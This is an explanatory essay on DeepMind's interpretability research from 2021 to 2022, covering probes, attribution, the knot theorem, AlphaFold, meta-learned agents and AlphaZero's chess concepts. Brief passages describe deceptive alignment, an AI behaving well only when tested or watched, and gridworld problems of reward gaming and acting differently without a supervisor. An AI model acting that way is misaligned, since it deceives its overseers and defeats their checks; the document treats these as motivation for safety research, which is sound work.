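# DeepMind's interpretability research and its safety framing, 2021 to 2022

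## What did interpretability and AI safety mean at DeepMind in 2021?

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it became known for programs that beat the best human players at Go. Those programs rely on neural networks, which learn from data or practice and develop abilities that nobody programmed into them. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned or how it computes its outputs.

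In 2021 several groups at DeepMind were doing interpretability research, on different systems and for different reasons, with little connection between them. In the best-known study, researchers looked for chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. By March 2023 interpretability had become a named line of safety work. That month the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, shared a talk about its plans, *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. The talk lists a project, led by Vladimir Mikulik, on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network runs. The team counted this work among its big bets for preventing catastrophe from advanced AI.

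### Networks, activations and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for the Georgetown think tank CSET, explains why such a function is hard to understand by first describing a simpler one, a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The linear model has two main parameters, one that multiplies age and one that multiplies schooling. If the age parameter is much larger, age counts for more in the prediction, provided the two inputs are on comparable scales. A neural network can have millions or billions of parameters, and most of them connect to other parameters instead of to named quantities such as age. Rudner and Toner dislike the usual phrase "black box" because anyone who has the network can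 look at every number in it, and the mathematics is well understood. But people lack a way to translate the numbers into concepts they care about, for example to explain why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

The computation runs in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers *h*, multiplies it by a table of weights *W*, adds constants *b*, applies a simple nonlinear function *f*, and passes the result *f*(*Wh* + *b*) to the next layer. The numbers a network computes at each layer are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

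A network's weights start out random. The training program runs the network on examples, measures the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can compare checkpoints to find out roughly when a piece of knowledge appeared.

Large language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Attention layers then alternate with MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"). An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. At the word "it", for example, a head might fetch information from the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP layer works on each token separately, using the multiply-and-add arithmetic described above.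 Each layer adds its output to the token's list of numbers *x* instead of replacing it, so *x* becomes *x* + attention(*x*), then the new *x* becomes *x* + MLP(*x*). This running sum, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. It makes a transformer easier to analyze, because the final sum can be split into the contributions of the separate parts.

### Ways of looking inside

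The word "interpretability" covered several quite different activities in 2021, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

Researchers use input attribution to work out which parts of an input mattered for an output. For an image classifier, the result is usually a saliency map. One simple method is to compute, for each pixel, how much the classifier's score for "dog" would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. In an example from Rudner and Toner, a map for a photograph of a German Shepherd might highlight the large muzzle, which dogs have and cats do not. In a real case they reproduce, the classifier identified a sailboat partly from the ocean around it. This is useful to know because such a classifier may do badly with a sailboat on a trailer. But the map covers only one image at a time and leaves out all the steps between the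 pixels and the label. Rudner and Toner add that it does not help an observer see what would have led to a different outcome.

Probing starts from a concept that a person already has. Suppose someone wants to know whether a chess network represents that a king is in check. They run the network on several thousand positions, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a linear model, *w*·*h* + *b*, called a linear probe, to predict "check" or "no check" from those activations alone. They then test the probe on positions that weren't used to fit it. If it does well, the information is present at that layer in a form that a linear model can read.

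A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describes this family of methods as top-down, because the researcher starts with a high-level concept and looks for it in the network. A probe therefore cannot find a concept that nobody thought to test. A good score also does not show that the network uses the information, since activations may carry a lot that later layers ignore. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The review notes that concept-based methods can be extended to change activations in this way, in the hope of strengthening concepts such as honesty inside a model.

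Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up, from weights and activations to an algorithm. A neat example from soon after 2021 appears in the talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*. The speaker had a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 plus 5 makes 3. Its activations showed odd circular and repeating patterns. Since the standard tool for periodic things is the Fourier transform, the speaker used it to rewrite the network's representation of its inputs as a sum of sine and cosine waves, and only a few frequencies turned out to matter. From there the algorithm came into view. Adding on a clock face is the same as making one rotation around a circle and then another, and the network was composing rotations. It can do so with ordinary arithmetic because of the school identity

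cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*,

which gives the cosine of the combined angle from the sines and cosines of the separate ones.

An account like this covers every input the network can receive, and other people can check it against the weights. But producing one takes a lot of labour and is hard to do for large networks. In 2021 the most impressive cases involved small pieces of larger systems. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had studied the part of an image network that detects curves, which has more than 50,000 parameters. They described its strategy in English and more or less rebuilt it by hand from that description. It was not yet known whether anything similar could work for a language model.

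### What the explanations were for

People also wanted these explanations for different purposes, one of which was scientific knowledge. A program that plays chess better than any human may have learned things about chess that no human knows, and how it learned them is interesting even if the program could never hurt anyone.

Another purpose was to give explanations to the people a system affects. This was the main concern of Rudner and Toner, who wrote about credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and self-driving cars. They pointed out that many laws and institutions assume someone can explain how a decision was made. A rejected job candidate may sue for discrimination, a bank customer may want to know why their credit limit is low, and a soldier may have to account for an action before a court-martial. If a neural network made the decision, the explanation may not exist. They also thought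 better interpretability would help with audits and with finding biased models before deployment. They were not optimistic about existing methods, and suggested that the best option for the time being might be to use simpler models wherever possible.

A third purpose was to detect dangerous reasoning. The worry is that a future system might understand that people are testing it and behave well because it is in training or under observation, even though it has aims its designers never intended. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Ordinary testing would be of little use against it, because a deceptive system and a well-intentioned one would give the same answers. Any difference would be in the computation that produced those answers, so people with this worry see interpretability as a possible source of evidence that more testing cannot supply.

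"Safety framing" means justifying research by its use against this last danger. This purpose sets a much higher standard than the other two. An explanation can serve a bank customer well even if it leaves out most of what the network computed, and a chess study succeeds if it finds some of what AlphaZero has learned. But someone checking for deception needs to be confident that nothing important is missing, including things nobody thought to look for. The method used is weak evidence of the purpose, since a probe could serve any of the three. Whether a study was safety research depends on what its authors said it was for and whether the result could plausibly serve that purpose.

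### The safety group and its 2018 scheme

DeepMind had people working on long-term AI safety well before 2021. The *Timeline of DeepMind* records a June 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and a co-author on "safely interruptible" agents, with a framework meant to guarantee that a machine will not learn to resist human attempts to intervene. That year the company also hired Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into what Business Insider called its AI safety group, though the reporter could not find out when the group had started. Two of the three had ties to people who worried about superintelligent machines. Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with existential risks, and Leike was also a research associate at the institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On his website at the time, Leike asked how to design or learn a good objective and how to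 avoid degenerate ways of satisfying it.

The group's early experiments looked at behaviour. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of very simple environments for agents that learn from reward. Each illustrates a safety problem, such as causing needless side effects, collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend, or behaving differently when the supervisor is absent. Each also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which scores what the designers wanted. They class a problem as one of specification if the visible reward differs from this hidden score, and as one of robustness if the two match but the reward is hard to earn reliably. Interpretability has no natural place in that division, since both categories concern what the agent does, and the hidden score is enough to judge that.

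It got a place the following year. On 27 September 2018 Krakovna, under the username Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a blog for the company's safety researchers. In its first post Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues divided technical AI safety into three areas:

- Specification: making sure that a system's behaviour matches what its operators truly intend.
- Robustness: making sure that it stays within safe limits when conditions change or someone feeds it hostile inputs.
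- Assurance: making sure that people can understand and control it while it operates.

The new category, assurance, covered monitoring a system and enforcing restrictions on it. Interpretability was an example of monitoring, and interruptibility, the subject of the 2016 paper, was an example of enforcement. DeepMind therefore already classed interpretability as safety work in 2018, but as a way to check systems that other methods were supposed to have made safe.

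The three categories caught on. An undated DeepMind page, *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful*, uses them to describe the work of its safety teams. A 2019 workshop at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, took its title from them, and the workshop's description, *Safe Machine Learning*, lists interpretability first under assurance. It describes the aim of assurance as determining whether a system works as intended before large-scale deployment, even without a formal specification of what the system should do. That is more ambitious than watching a system in operation, and closer to what the alignment team would later want. By 2021 CSET was using the same categories for policymakers. It defined assurance as establishing that human operators can easily analyse and understand a system, which makes the term nearly a synonym for interpretability.

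The scheme leaves open whether a method that works on today's systems would still work on a system more capable than the people overseeing it. When the post came out, Rohin Shah, who later led DeepMind's Alignment Team, did not consider this a fault, because the post classified problems and he saw scalability as a requirement for solutions.

Two months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Leike and colleagues, explained more fully what the safety researchers hoped to get from interpretability. Their plan was to use the user's feedback to learn a model of what the user wants, and then to train an agent to satisfy that model. They list five ways to establish trust in such an agent: sensible design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a network has some property) and theoretical guarantees. They also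 imagine "safety certificates", evidence that would persuade an outside party to trust a system. Interpretability could provide some of that evidence.

The paragraph on interpretability is short. It describes deep networks as mostly opaque but cites preliminary results as reasons for optimism. One is a method for measuring how sensitive a model is to high-level human concepts, similar to what the AlphaZero researchers would later do. Tom McGrath, who went on to lead the AlphaZero study, is among the many people thanked for detailed feedback, so there was some contact between the safety group and the people behind the chess work. Still, the discussion of trust contains no scenario in which an agent behaves well only because someone is watching. The closest remark, elsewhere in the agenda, is that a model trained to describe its own representations in natural language would have to do so without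 producing rationalizations.

In the following years, safety at DeepMind also included much research on reliability in the ordinary engineering sense. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the research leader Pushmeet Kohli compared this work to keeping a bridge standing, which is part of building the bridge rather than a side project for a separate team. On that view, research on how a network works could count as safety research without reference to deception or catastrophe.

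In November 2021 Lucas Perry asked Shah what DeepMind's safety team was doing, in an interview published as the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*. "No one thing," Shah answered. The team was reasonably large, and its many projects had little in common beyond being about alignment. Shah himself was looking for real examples of inner alignment failures, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its designers meant to train into it, and trying to make the arguments about AI risk more precise. He did not mention interpretability. He was speaking off the cuff near the end of a long conversation, so some of the team may have been working on it, but he would probably have mentioned it if it had already been one of the team's main priorities.

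## What other work on understanding models was DeepMind doing?

The month after Shah's interview, *Nature* published a study in which DeepMind researchers and university mathematicians used a trained neural network to find a new theorem about knots. It was one of several DeepMind papers from 2020 to 2022 about what networks had learned or why they behaved as they did. The subjects included pure mathematics, protein structure and agents in tiny mazes. Only some authors connected their work with safety.

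### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants come from algebra, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others, such as volume, come from the hyperbolic geometry of the space around the knot. The two kinds belong to different branches of mathematics, and mathematicians knew of almost no connections between them.

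Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, guessed that the geometry of a knot would predict its signature. They used software to generate about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots with 80 crossings, and computed their signatures and a range of geometric measurements. They then trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 300 units, to predict the signature from the geometry. On knots it had not seen in training, the network was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, and was never off by more than 2. This accuracy meant that the geometry and the signature had to be related, though nobody yet knew how.

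The next step was input attribution. For each measurement *x*ᵢ the researchers computed

*r*ᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ |∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ|,

where *L* is the network's error on one knot and the sum runs over all *N* knots in the dataset. As in a saliency map, the derivative measures sensitivity to a small change, but the average over the whole dataset ranks the measurements in general instead of explaining a single prediction. Three measurements stood out. A new network that received only those three did about as well as the original, which confirmed that the ranking was not misleading.

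All three measurements describe a doughnut-shaped surface that encloses the knot like a tube. The surface becomes a parallelogram when it is cut open and laid flat. One side, *λ*, corresponds to a trip along the knot, and the other, *μ*, to a trip once around the tube. The two sides give three measurements because *μ* is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part.

From this point the mathematicians did the work. They combined the three measurements into one new quantity, the natural slope:

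slope = Re(*λ*/*μ*) = *λ* Re(*μ*)/|*μ*|².

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. If the two sides meet at a right angle, the real part of *μ* is zero and so is the slope. A plot of signature against slope was close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A linear model using only the slope also reached 78%, so the slope contained everything the network had extracted from the geometry.

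The proof is in a companion paper by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, which also gives figures for single knots. For a knot called 12a52, *λ* is 27.72 and *μ* is −1.284 + 0.515*i*, so the slope is 27.72 × (−1.284) / (1.284² + 0.515²), or about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. For the simpler stevedore knot the slope is 1.83 and the signature is 0. The rule is therefore approximate, and the mathematicians needed a bound on the error. They first conjectured that

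|2*σ* − slope| < *c*₁ vol + *c*₂,

where *σ* is the signature, vol is the volume and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants.

Several large datasets supported this, but it was false. The team built about 36,000 special knots to test it and found counterexamples. The reason is easiest to see if one takes three strands of a knot that run in the same direction and gives them *q* full twists. The slope falls by about 9*q* and the signature by about 4*q*, so the gap between 2*σ* and the slope grows roughly in step with *q*, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The theorem that they finally proved includes one more geometric quantity, the injectivity radius, which becomes small when the space around the knot contains a very short loop:

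|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* · vol / inj³.

In their data a constant *c* of about 0.3 would be enough.

The stated purpose was to guide mathematicians' intuition. The researchers wanted to understand knots and treated the network as a disposable tool, which anyone could train within hours on one graphics processor. They did not try to work out how it turned three numbers into a knot's signature.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, soon objected that the network's role had been exaggerated. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) divided the knot project into eleven steps and found machine learning in two of them, the accuracy test and the selection of the three measurements. He thought conventional statistics would probably have found the same thing, given only a dozen inputs and millions of examples. This is a good argument against calling the theorem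 a discovery by AI, but a weaker one against the attribution method, which identified the right quantities even if a simpler tool could have done so too.

Davis had a higher opinion of the paper's other result, which was in a field of algebra called representation theory. The network had to predict a polynomial from a graph with as many as 362,880 nodes, too large for anyone to take in. Attribution showed that edges of one type were unusually common in the parts of the graph that mattered to the prediction, even though the network's input did not include edge types. The mathematicians had not expected this pattern, and it led them to a theorem and a proposed solution to a conjecture that was then 40 years old.

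### Protein structures from the middle of AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the system's design and accuracy, with one short section on how it arrives at a structure.

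AlphaFold doesn't produce a visible protein structure until near the end. Its main network consists of 48 blocks that exchange information between two tables, one about related proteins and one about pairs of amino acids. A separate part, the structure module, produces coordinates for the atoms only after the last block. So the researchers froze the main network and trained a new structure module for each of the 48 blocks, to produce a structure from that block's activations. AlphaFold goes through the blocks four times, feeding its earlier result back in each time, so they got 192 intermediate structures for every protein.

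After the first few blocks, the structures usually improved smoothly. For an easy protein called LmrP, the network reached the final shape within the first few layers. For ORF8, a harder protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces repeatedly and needed nearly its full depth to reach a good structure. Hard proteins like this one help explain why such a deep network is useful.

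The method resembles probing, but researchers normally keep a probe simple so that they can credit its success to the network. A structure module is a powerful network in its own right, and one trained on an early block might learn to do part of the remaining work itself. Jumper and colleagues describe each intermediate structure as the network's "belief" at that block, but it would be safer to call it the best structure that a trained structure module could get out of that block. The contrast between LmrP and ORF8 is still informative, because the same structure modules produced both series of structures.

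"Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" (2021) aims to speed up the work of structural biologists and makes no argument about safety. It reports the model's intermediate structures and the results of ablations, experiments in which researchers removed a component and measured how much accuracy fell. An engineer trying to improve the system would want both.

### Comparing agents with an ideal agent

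The safety researchers had begun to look inside networks a year earlier, with much smaller systems. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn how to learn. Its last author was Ortega, who co-wrote the 2018 scheme of specification, robustness and assurance. The other authors included McGrath, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Miljan Martic, who also co-wrote the gridworlds paper.

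Suppose an agent has to predict the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. After 20 tosses it gets a new coin with a new bias, and so on for a very large number of coins. Training adjusts the agent's weights across all the coins, but the weights are fixed while it predicts any one coin, so it can adapt to that coin only by storing information in its activations. Researchers call this meta-learning. Ortega and others had earlier predicted on theoretical grounds that such training, if it goes to completion, produces a Bayes-optimal agent, one that uses the evidence as well as probability theory allows. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the ideal estimate of the probability that the next toss is heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *h* heads in *n* tosses, so two heads in three tosses give 3/5. An ideal agent needs to store only the number of heads and the number of tails.

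The theory also predicted that a trained network would keep track of equivalent information internally. Mikulik and colleagues tested both predictions on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten were prediction tasks like the coin task. In the other four, the agent chose repeatedly between two slot machines and had to balance trying both against using the better one. The agents were recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next.

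The trained agents behaved almost identically to the ideal ones. Ten separate training runs on the same task differed early on, then converged on the ideal solution.

For the internal comparison the authors borrowed the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine *M* simulates machine *N* if there is a map *φ* from the states of *N* to the states of *M* that meets two conditions:

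- If an input takes *N* from state *s* to state *s′*, the same input takes *M* from *φ*(*s*) to *φ*(*s′*).
- In state *φ*(*s*), *M* gives the same output as *N* gives in state *s*.

Real networks meet these conditions only approximately. The researchers gave both agents identical inputs, recorded their states, and trained a small network as *φ*. They then measured how far the mapped states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when they computed it from the mapped states.

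The ideal agent could simulate the trained one closely, but the trained agent could not always simulate the ideal one. The paper uses the coin example to explain why. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because the counts are the same, but the trained agent may be in two different states. A map from the trained agent's states to the ideal agent's can send both to the same state, but a map in the other direction cannot send one state to two. Training does not reward the agent for discarding useless information about the order of the tosses, so it is not surprising if some of it stays.

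A control experiment weakens part of the evidence, because the states of untrained networks often mapped onto the ideal states about as well as those of trained ones. The researchers suspected that a large random recurrent network stores every sequence of inputs as a distinct memory state, from which a flexible map can recover almost anything. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence of similar computation unless the outputs match too.

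The introduction gives safety as one of several reasons for the work, alongside better architectures and training tasks. The section on broader impact calls understanding advanced systems essential for deploying them safely. It suggests that researchers might one day build automatic monitoring tools and sort agents into equivalent classes, so that a finding about one agent would apply to its whole class. The team expected most of the method to scale well to more complex agents, and saw the main difficulty in generating test inputs that cover enough of an agent's possible experiences. They also noted that in more complex tasks researchers usually cannot calculate the ideal solution, and training may not reach it.

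Later work on safety used the result. An ideal Bayesian agent maximizes only its average return, and in an unfamiliar situation it acts as if it knew how uncertain it was. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) treats both traits as defects in "safety-critical situations" and describes changes to meta-learning that made agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge.

### Testing what an agent responds to

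McGrath and Mikulik also co-wrote *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), a technical report by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. They gave their affiliation as "AGI Safety Analysis, DeepMind", and the abstract opens with the worry that machine learning systems become harder to predict and understand as they become more powerful. The report works through six questions that an analyst might ask about an agent. For each one, the analyst has to change something and see what happens, because watching the agent is not enough.

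In one case, an agent walks through a small maze to collect a reward pill on the left or right, and the floor is either grass or sand. In ordinary episodes the floor type correlates with the pill's side, so an agent can succeed by looking for the pill or by looking at the floor. The analyst has two trained agents that both nearly always reach the pill. If *R* is the side where the pill is and *T* is the side where the agent ends up, P(*T* = left | *R* = left) is close to 1 for both agents, and observing more ordinary episodes will not distinguish them.

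The analyst therefore puts the pill on the left, whatever the floor. In causal notation, the resulting probability is P(*T* = left | do(*R* = left)), where "do" means that someone has set the value rather than observed it. An agent that looks for the pill still goes left. But an agent that goes left on grass and right on sand now finds the pill only about half the time, because the floor no longer depends on the pill and is grass about half the time. This test showed that one of the two agents was following the pill and the other the floor.

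The second agent has the same fault as an image classifier that recognizes a sailboat by the ocean around it, and it would fail in any maze where the usual link between floor and pill does not hold. A saliency map might have raised this suspicion, but intervention shows directly what the agent would have done in different circumstances. The method also works on any kind of agent, because it does not require looking inside the network. However, someone has to suspect the floor before they can test it, and they need a simulator in which they can change the agent's environment. Like other tests of behaviour, the method would also be of limited use against deceptive alignment.

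### Where in-context learning comes from

Large language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, surprised researchers because nobody had trained the models specifically for it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated what in the training produced this ability.

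The researchers trained a small transformer on pictures of handwritten characters from many alphabets rather than on text. Each training sequence contained eight labeled pictures, followed by a ninth whose label the model had to predict. A character always had the same label, so the model could memorize the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead copy the label from those earlier examples.

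Two tests separated these strategies. In the first, the model was given four examples each of two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and had to label another example. Memorized labels could not help, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the second, the final character was familiar but did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to rely on what it had stored in its weights.

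The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the model learned in context and the worse it remembered labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, so that each became rarer, had the same effect. So did giving a character several possible labels, much as a word can have several meanings. To the researchers' surprise, using more varied drawings of each character also helped, because the added difficulty hurt memorization more than it hurt learning in context. In some runs, the model first learned in context and later drifted back towards memorizing.

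Language models can both learn in context and memorize, but the model in these experiments had not yet done both well. Every character had been equally common, whereas in natural language a few words are very common and most are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the frequency of the item with rank *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*α*. With *α* = 0 all items are equally common, and the model learned only in context. With a large *α* it memorized the common characters and stopped learning in context. Near *α* = 1 it did both well, and *α* is also about 1 in many natural languages. The paper called this match a coincidence and warned that the best value might differ under other training conditions.

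The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size and depth never learned in context on this data, whatever settings Chan and colleagues tried. This is compatible with Mikulik and colleagues' finding that recurrent agents can learn within an episode, because those agents got a new coin every episode and had no fixed answer to memorize, so they were directly trained to learn that way. Chan and colleagues were studying when the ability appears without such direct training.

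They hoped to contribute to a scientific understanding of language models and to help people design training data for other domains. They compared the weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly, and the context to the hippocampus, which stores recent events. On a checklist at the end of the paper, they answered "N/A" when asked whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society.

### Shared people, methods and aims

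The five papers fall into three groups by author. Hassabis and Kohli co-wrote both *Nature* papers, and Mikulik, McGrath and Delétang co-wrote both safety papers. Chan's paper shared no authors with the others, but one of its authors, Jane Wang, had worked with Ortega on the theory that Mikulik and colleagues tested, and they thanked Wang for comments on their paper. So at least some of the people studying cognition and some of those studying safety were reading each other's work.

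The five studies shared no common method. Only the AlphaFold and meta-learning studies examined activations in any detail, and none of the five recovered an algorithm from a network's weights, as mechanistic interpretability tries to do. Mikulik and colleagues came closest by checking whether the network's internal states corresponded to an ideal algorithm, which they could describe completely because the tasks were simple enough to solve on paper. The other researchers also had something outside the network to check their explanations against: a proof, a protein structure measured in the laboratory, or an environment or dataset they had designed. Nobody has an equivalent for the hidden aims of an advanced system, so success in these studies was only limited evidence that similar methods would uncover such aims.

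The aims differed most clearly between the Chan and Mikulik papers, which both studied networks that learn from experience without changing their weights. Chan and colleagues considered this a powerful capability and suggested that developers might be missing a chance to give it to models outside language. Mikulik and colleagues expected it to be important in future AI systems and wanted people to understand it before relying on those systems. They acknowledged that better understanding would probably also help people build more capable systems, but judged that the benefits clearly outweighed this risk.

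These groups overlapped. The AlphaZero study's authors included McGrath, who also worked on the two safety papers, and Nenad Tomašev, who also worked on the two knot papers.

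## How did the AlphaZero study look for chess concepts inside the network?

The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* came out in November 2021, and McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version under the same title in *PNAS* a year later. The nine authors came from DeepMind, Google and Harvard, and included Hassabis and Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They wanted to find out whether a program that had taught itself chess had learned concepts like those human players use. They mainly used linear probes, which are simple models, to test which chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. They fitted thousands of these probes, at every layer and at many points in training.

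### A player without human teachers

Earlier chess programs depended on knowledge that people had written into them. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searched huge numbers of possible continuations and scored the resulting positions with a formula written by its programmers, which might add points for a bishop and subtract them for an exposed king. AlphaZero started with only the rules. According to DeepMind (2018), it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

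Researchers had already found human concepts in other networks. Some units in image classifiers respond to recognizable objects, and the activations of some language models contain the grammatical structure of a sentence. But people had chosen the labels for those pictures and written the text, so the concepts may have come from the data. AlphaZero is a harder test because its training included no human games and didn't reward human-like play. If its activations contained human chess concepts, the network must have learned them from the game itself.

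The test is harder for some concepts than for others. Check is part of the rules, and any strong player has to deal with it, so we would expect to find some trace of it in AlphaZero. It is less obvious that a self-taught player would develop something close to a human programmer's formula for king safety.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search procedure that uses those evaluations to explore what might happen next. The study probed only the network, which plays much weaker chess on its own than the full program that beat Stockfish. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, later compared AlphaZero with and without search in a tournament between chess programs. With 400 search simulations per move, it reached a rating of 2470 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference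 between two players' ratings. When it played the network's top-ranked move without any search, it reached 1777. By the usual formula, a player 693 points behind would score about 2% against the stronger one. The network alone solved 56.1% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% with search.

### The network and its training

The network's input, *z*₀, is a list of numbers that describes the current position, the positions just before it, and details such as castling rights. The network outputs a probability for each possible next move and a value, *v*, which is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During play, the search tries promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and then explores more continuations of the moves that turned out well.

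AlphaZero's network has 20 layers between input and output (strictly, each is a block of two layers, but the study counts a block as one layer). Each layer adds its result to its input, as in a transformer, but AlphaZero uses convolutions instead of attention. A convolution computes new numbers for a square from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, so information about a rook on the far side of the board needs several layers to reach the king it attacks.

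At each depth, the network computes 256 numbers for every square of the board, or 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations. None of them is labelled, so a probe has to find the useful ones.

The researchers trained AlphaZero for a million steps, slightly longer than the original. At each step, the training program drew 4,096 positions from the most recent million positions of self-play and adjusted the weights so that the network better predicted how the search had distributed its effort over the possible moves and who won the game. After every thousand steps, the updated network was used to generate new games. Because one of the targets came from the search, training pushed the network to reproduce in a single pass some of what the search had found by looking ahead.

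### Concepts as functions

A concept, in this study, is a function written in advance that assigns a number to a chess position. The simplest ones are yes-or-no questions. For the bishop pair, for example,

*c*(*z*₀) = 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Other concepts have whole-number values, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or continuous values, such as a mobility score, which compares how freely the two sides' pieces can move.

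The researchers took 93 of these concepts from Stockfish 8, which scores a position by adding up separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other things. Each term is a piece of human chess knowledge already written as code. The 93 concepts include the total score. Stockfish's developers removed this handwritten evaluation in 2023, but the old version is still useful to researchers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the same Stockfish 8 concepts to study a newer chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

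McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Many describe specific facts about the board, such as whether the side to move is in check, whether it can capture the opponent's queen, or whether it has a pawn pinned to its king, so that moving the pawn off the line would expose the king to attack. The mate threat concept is true when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn.

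Defining the concepts in code makes them precise and lets a computer label any number of positions, but it also narrows them. Kramnik's idea of king safety is surely richer than Stockfish's, which has to be quick to compute. The study's "king safety" probe measures how well AlphaZero's activations predict Stockfish's formula, so a poor result might mean only that AlphaZero evaluates king safety differently, and possibly better.

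The researchers picked 100,000 human games at random from ChessBase, a large commercial archive, and computed the concept values and AlphaZero's activations for every position. They removed duplicates because the same opening positions occur in thousands of games and would otherwise have appeared in both the training and the test data. For concepts with many possible values, they drew 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to choose settings and another 30,000 for the final test.

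The researchers balanced the data for yes-or-no concepts so that half the examples were positive. Otherwise, a probe for a rare event could score very well by always predicting "no". Balancing reduced the data for rare concepts, to 50,363 training positions in the worst case.

### Fitting the probes

The probes had the usual linear form,

*g*(*z*_*d*) = *w*·*z*_*d* + *b*,

where *z*_*d* stands for the activations at depth *d* and *w* holds one weight for each of them. For a yes-or-no concept, the researchers passed the result through an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. They then looked for the weights that minimize

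(*g*(*z*_*d*) − *c*(*z*₀))² + *λ*|*w*|,

with the first term averaged over the training positions. It measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true concept values. The second term, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, multiplied by a number *λ* that sets how much the penalty counts.

A probe has 16,384 weights and at most 100,000 examples, so without the penalty it could fit accidental patterns in the training positions that would not hold in new ones. The penalty adds to the total for every nonzero weight. If *λ* is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005, so it is useful only if it reduces the average squared error by more than that.

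An L1 penalty also sets many weights to exactly zero. A penalty on the squares of the weights would shrink them without eliminating them, because reducing a weight from 0.01 to 0 barely lowers the penalty. An L1 penalty uses absolute values, so reducing a weight by a given amount lowers the penalty equally, however small the weight already is. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning that it drops activations that contribute too little and uses only a small part of those available. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), a later study of a different chess model, uses the same kind of penalty to find the smallest set of neurons that can identify a concept.

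A probe fits chance patterns in its training data if *λ* is too small and ignores useful activations if *λ* is too large. The researchers chose the value that worked best on positions set aside for this purpose. They did not change AlphaZero's weights while fitting the probes, so any information a probe found was already in the network.

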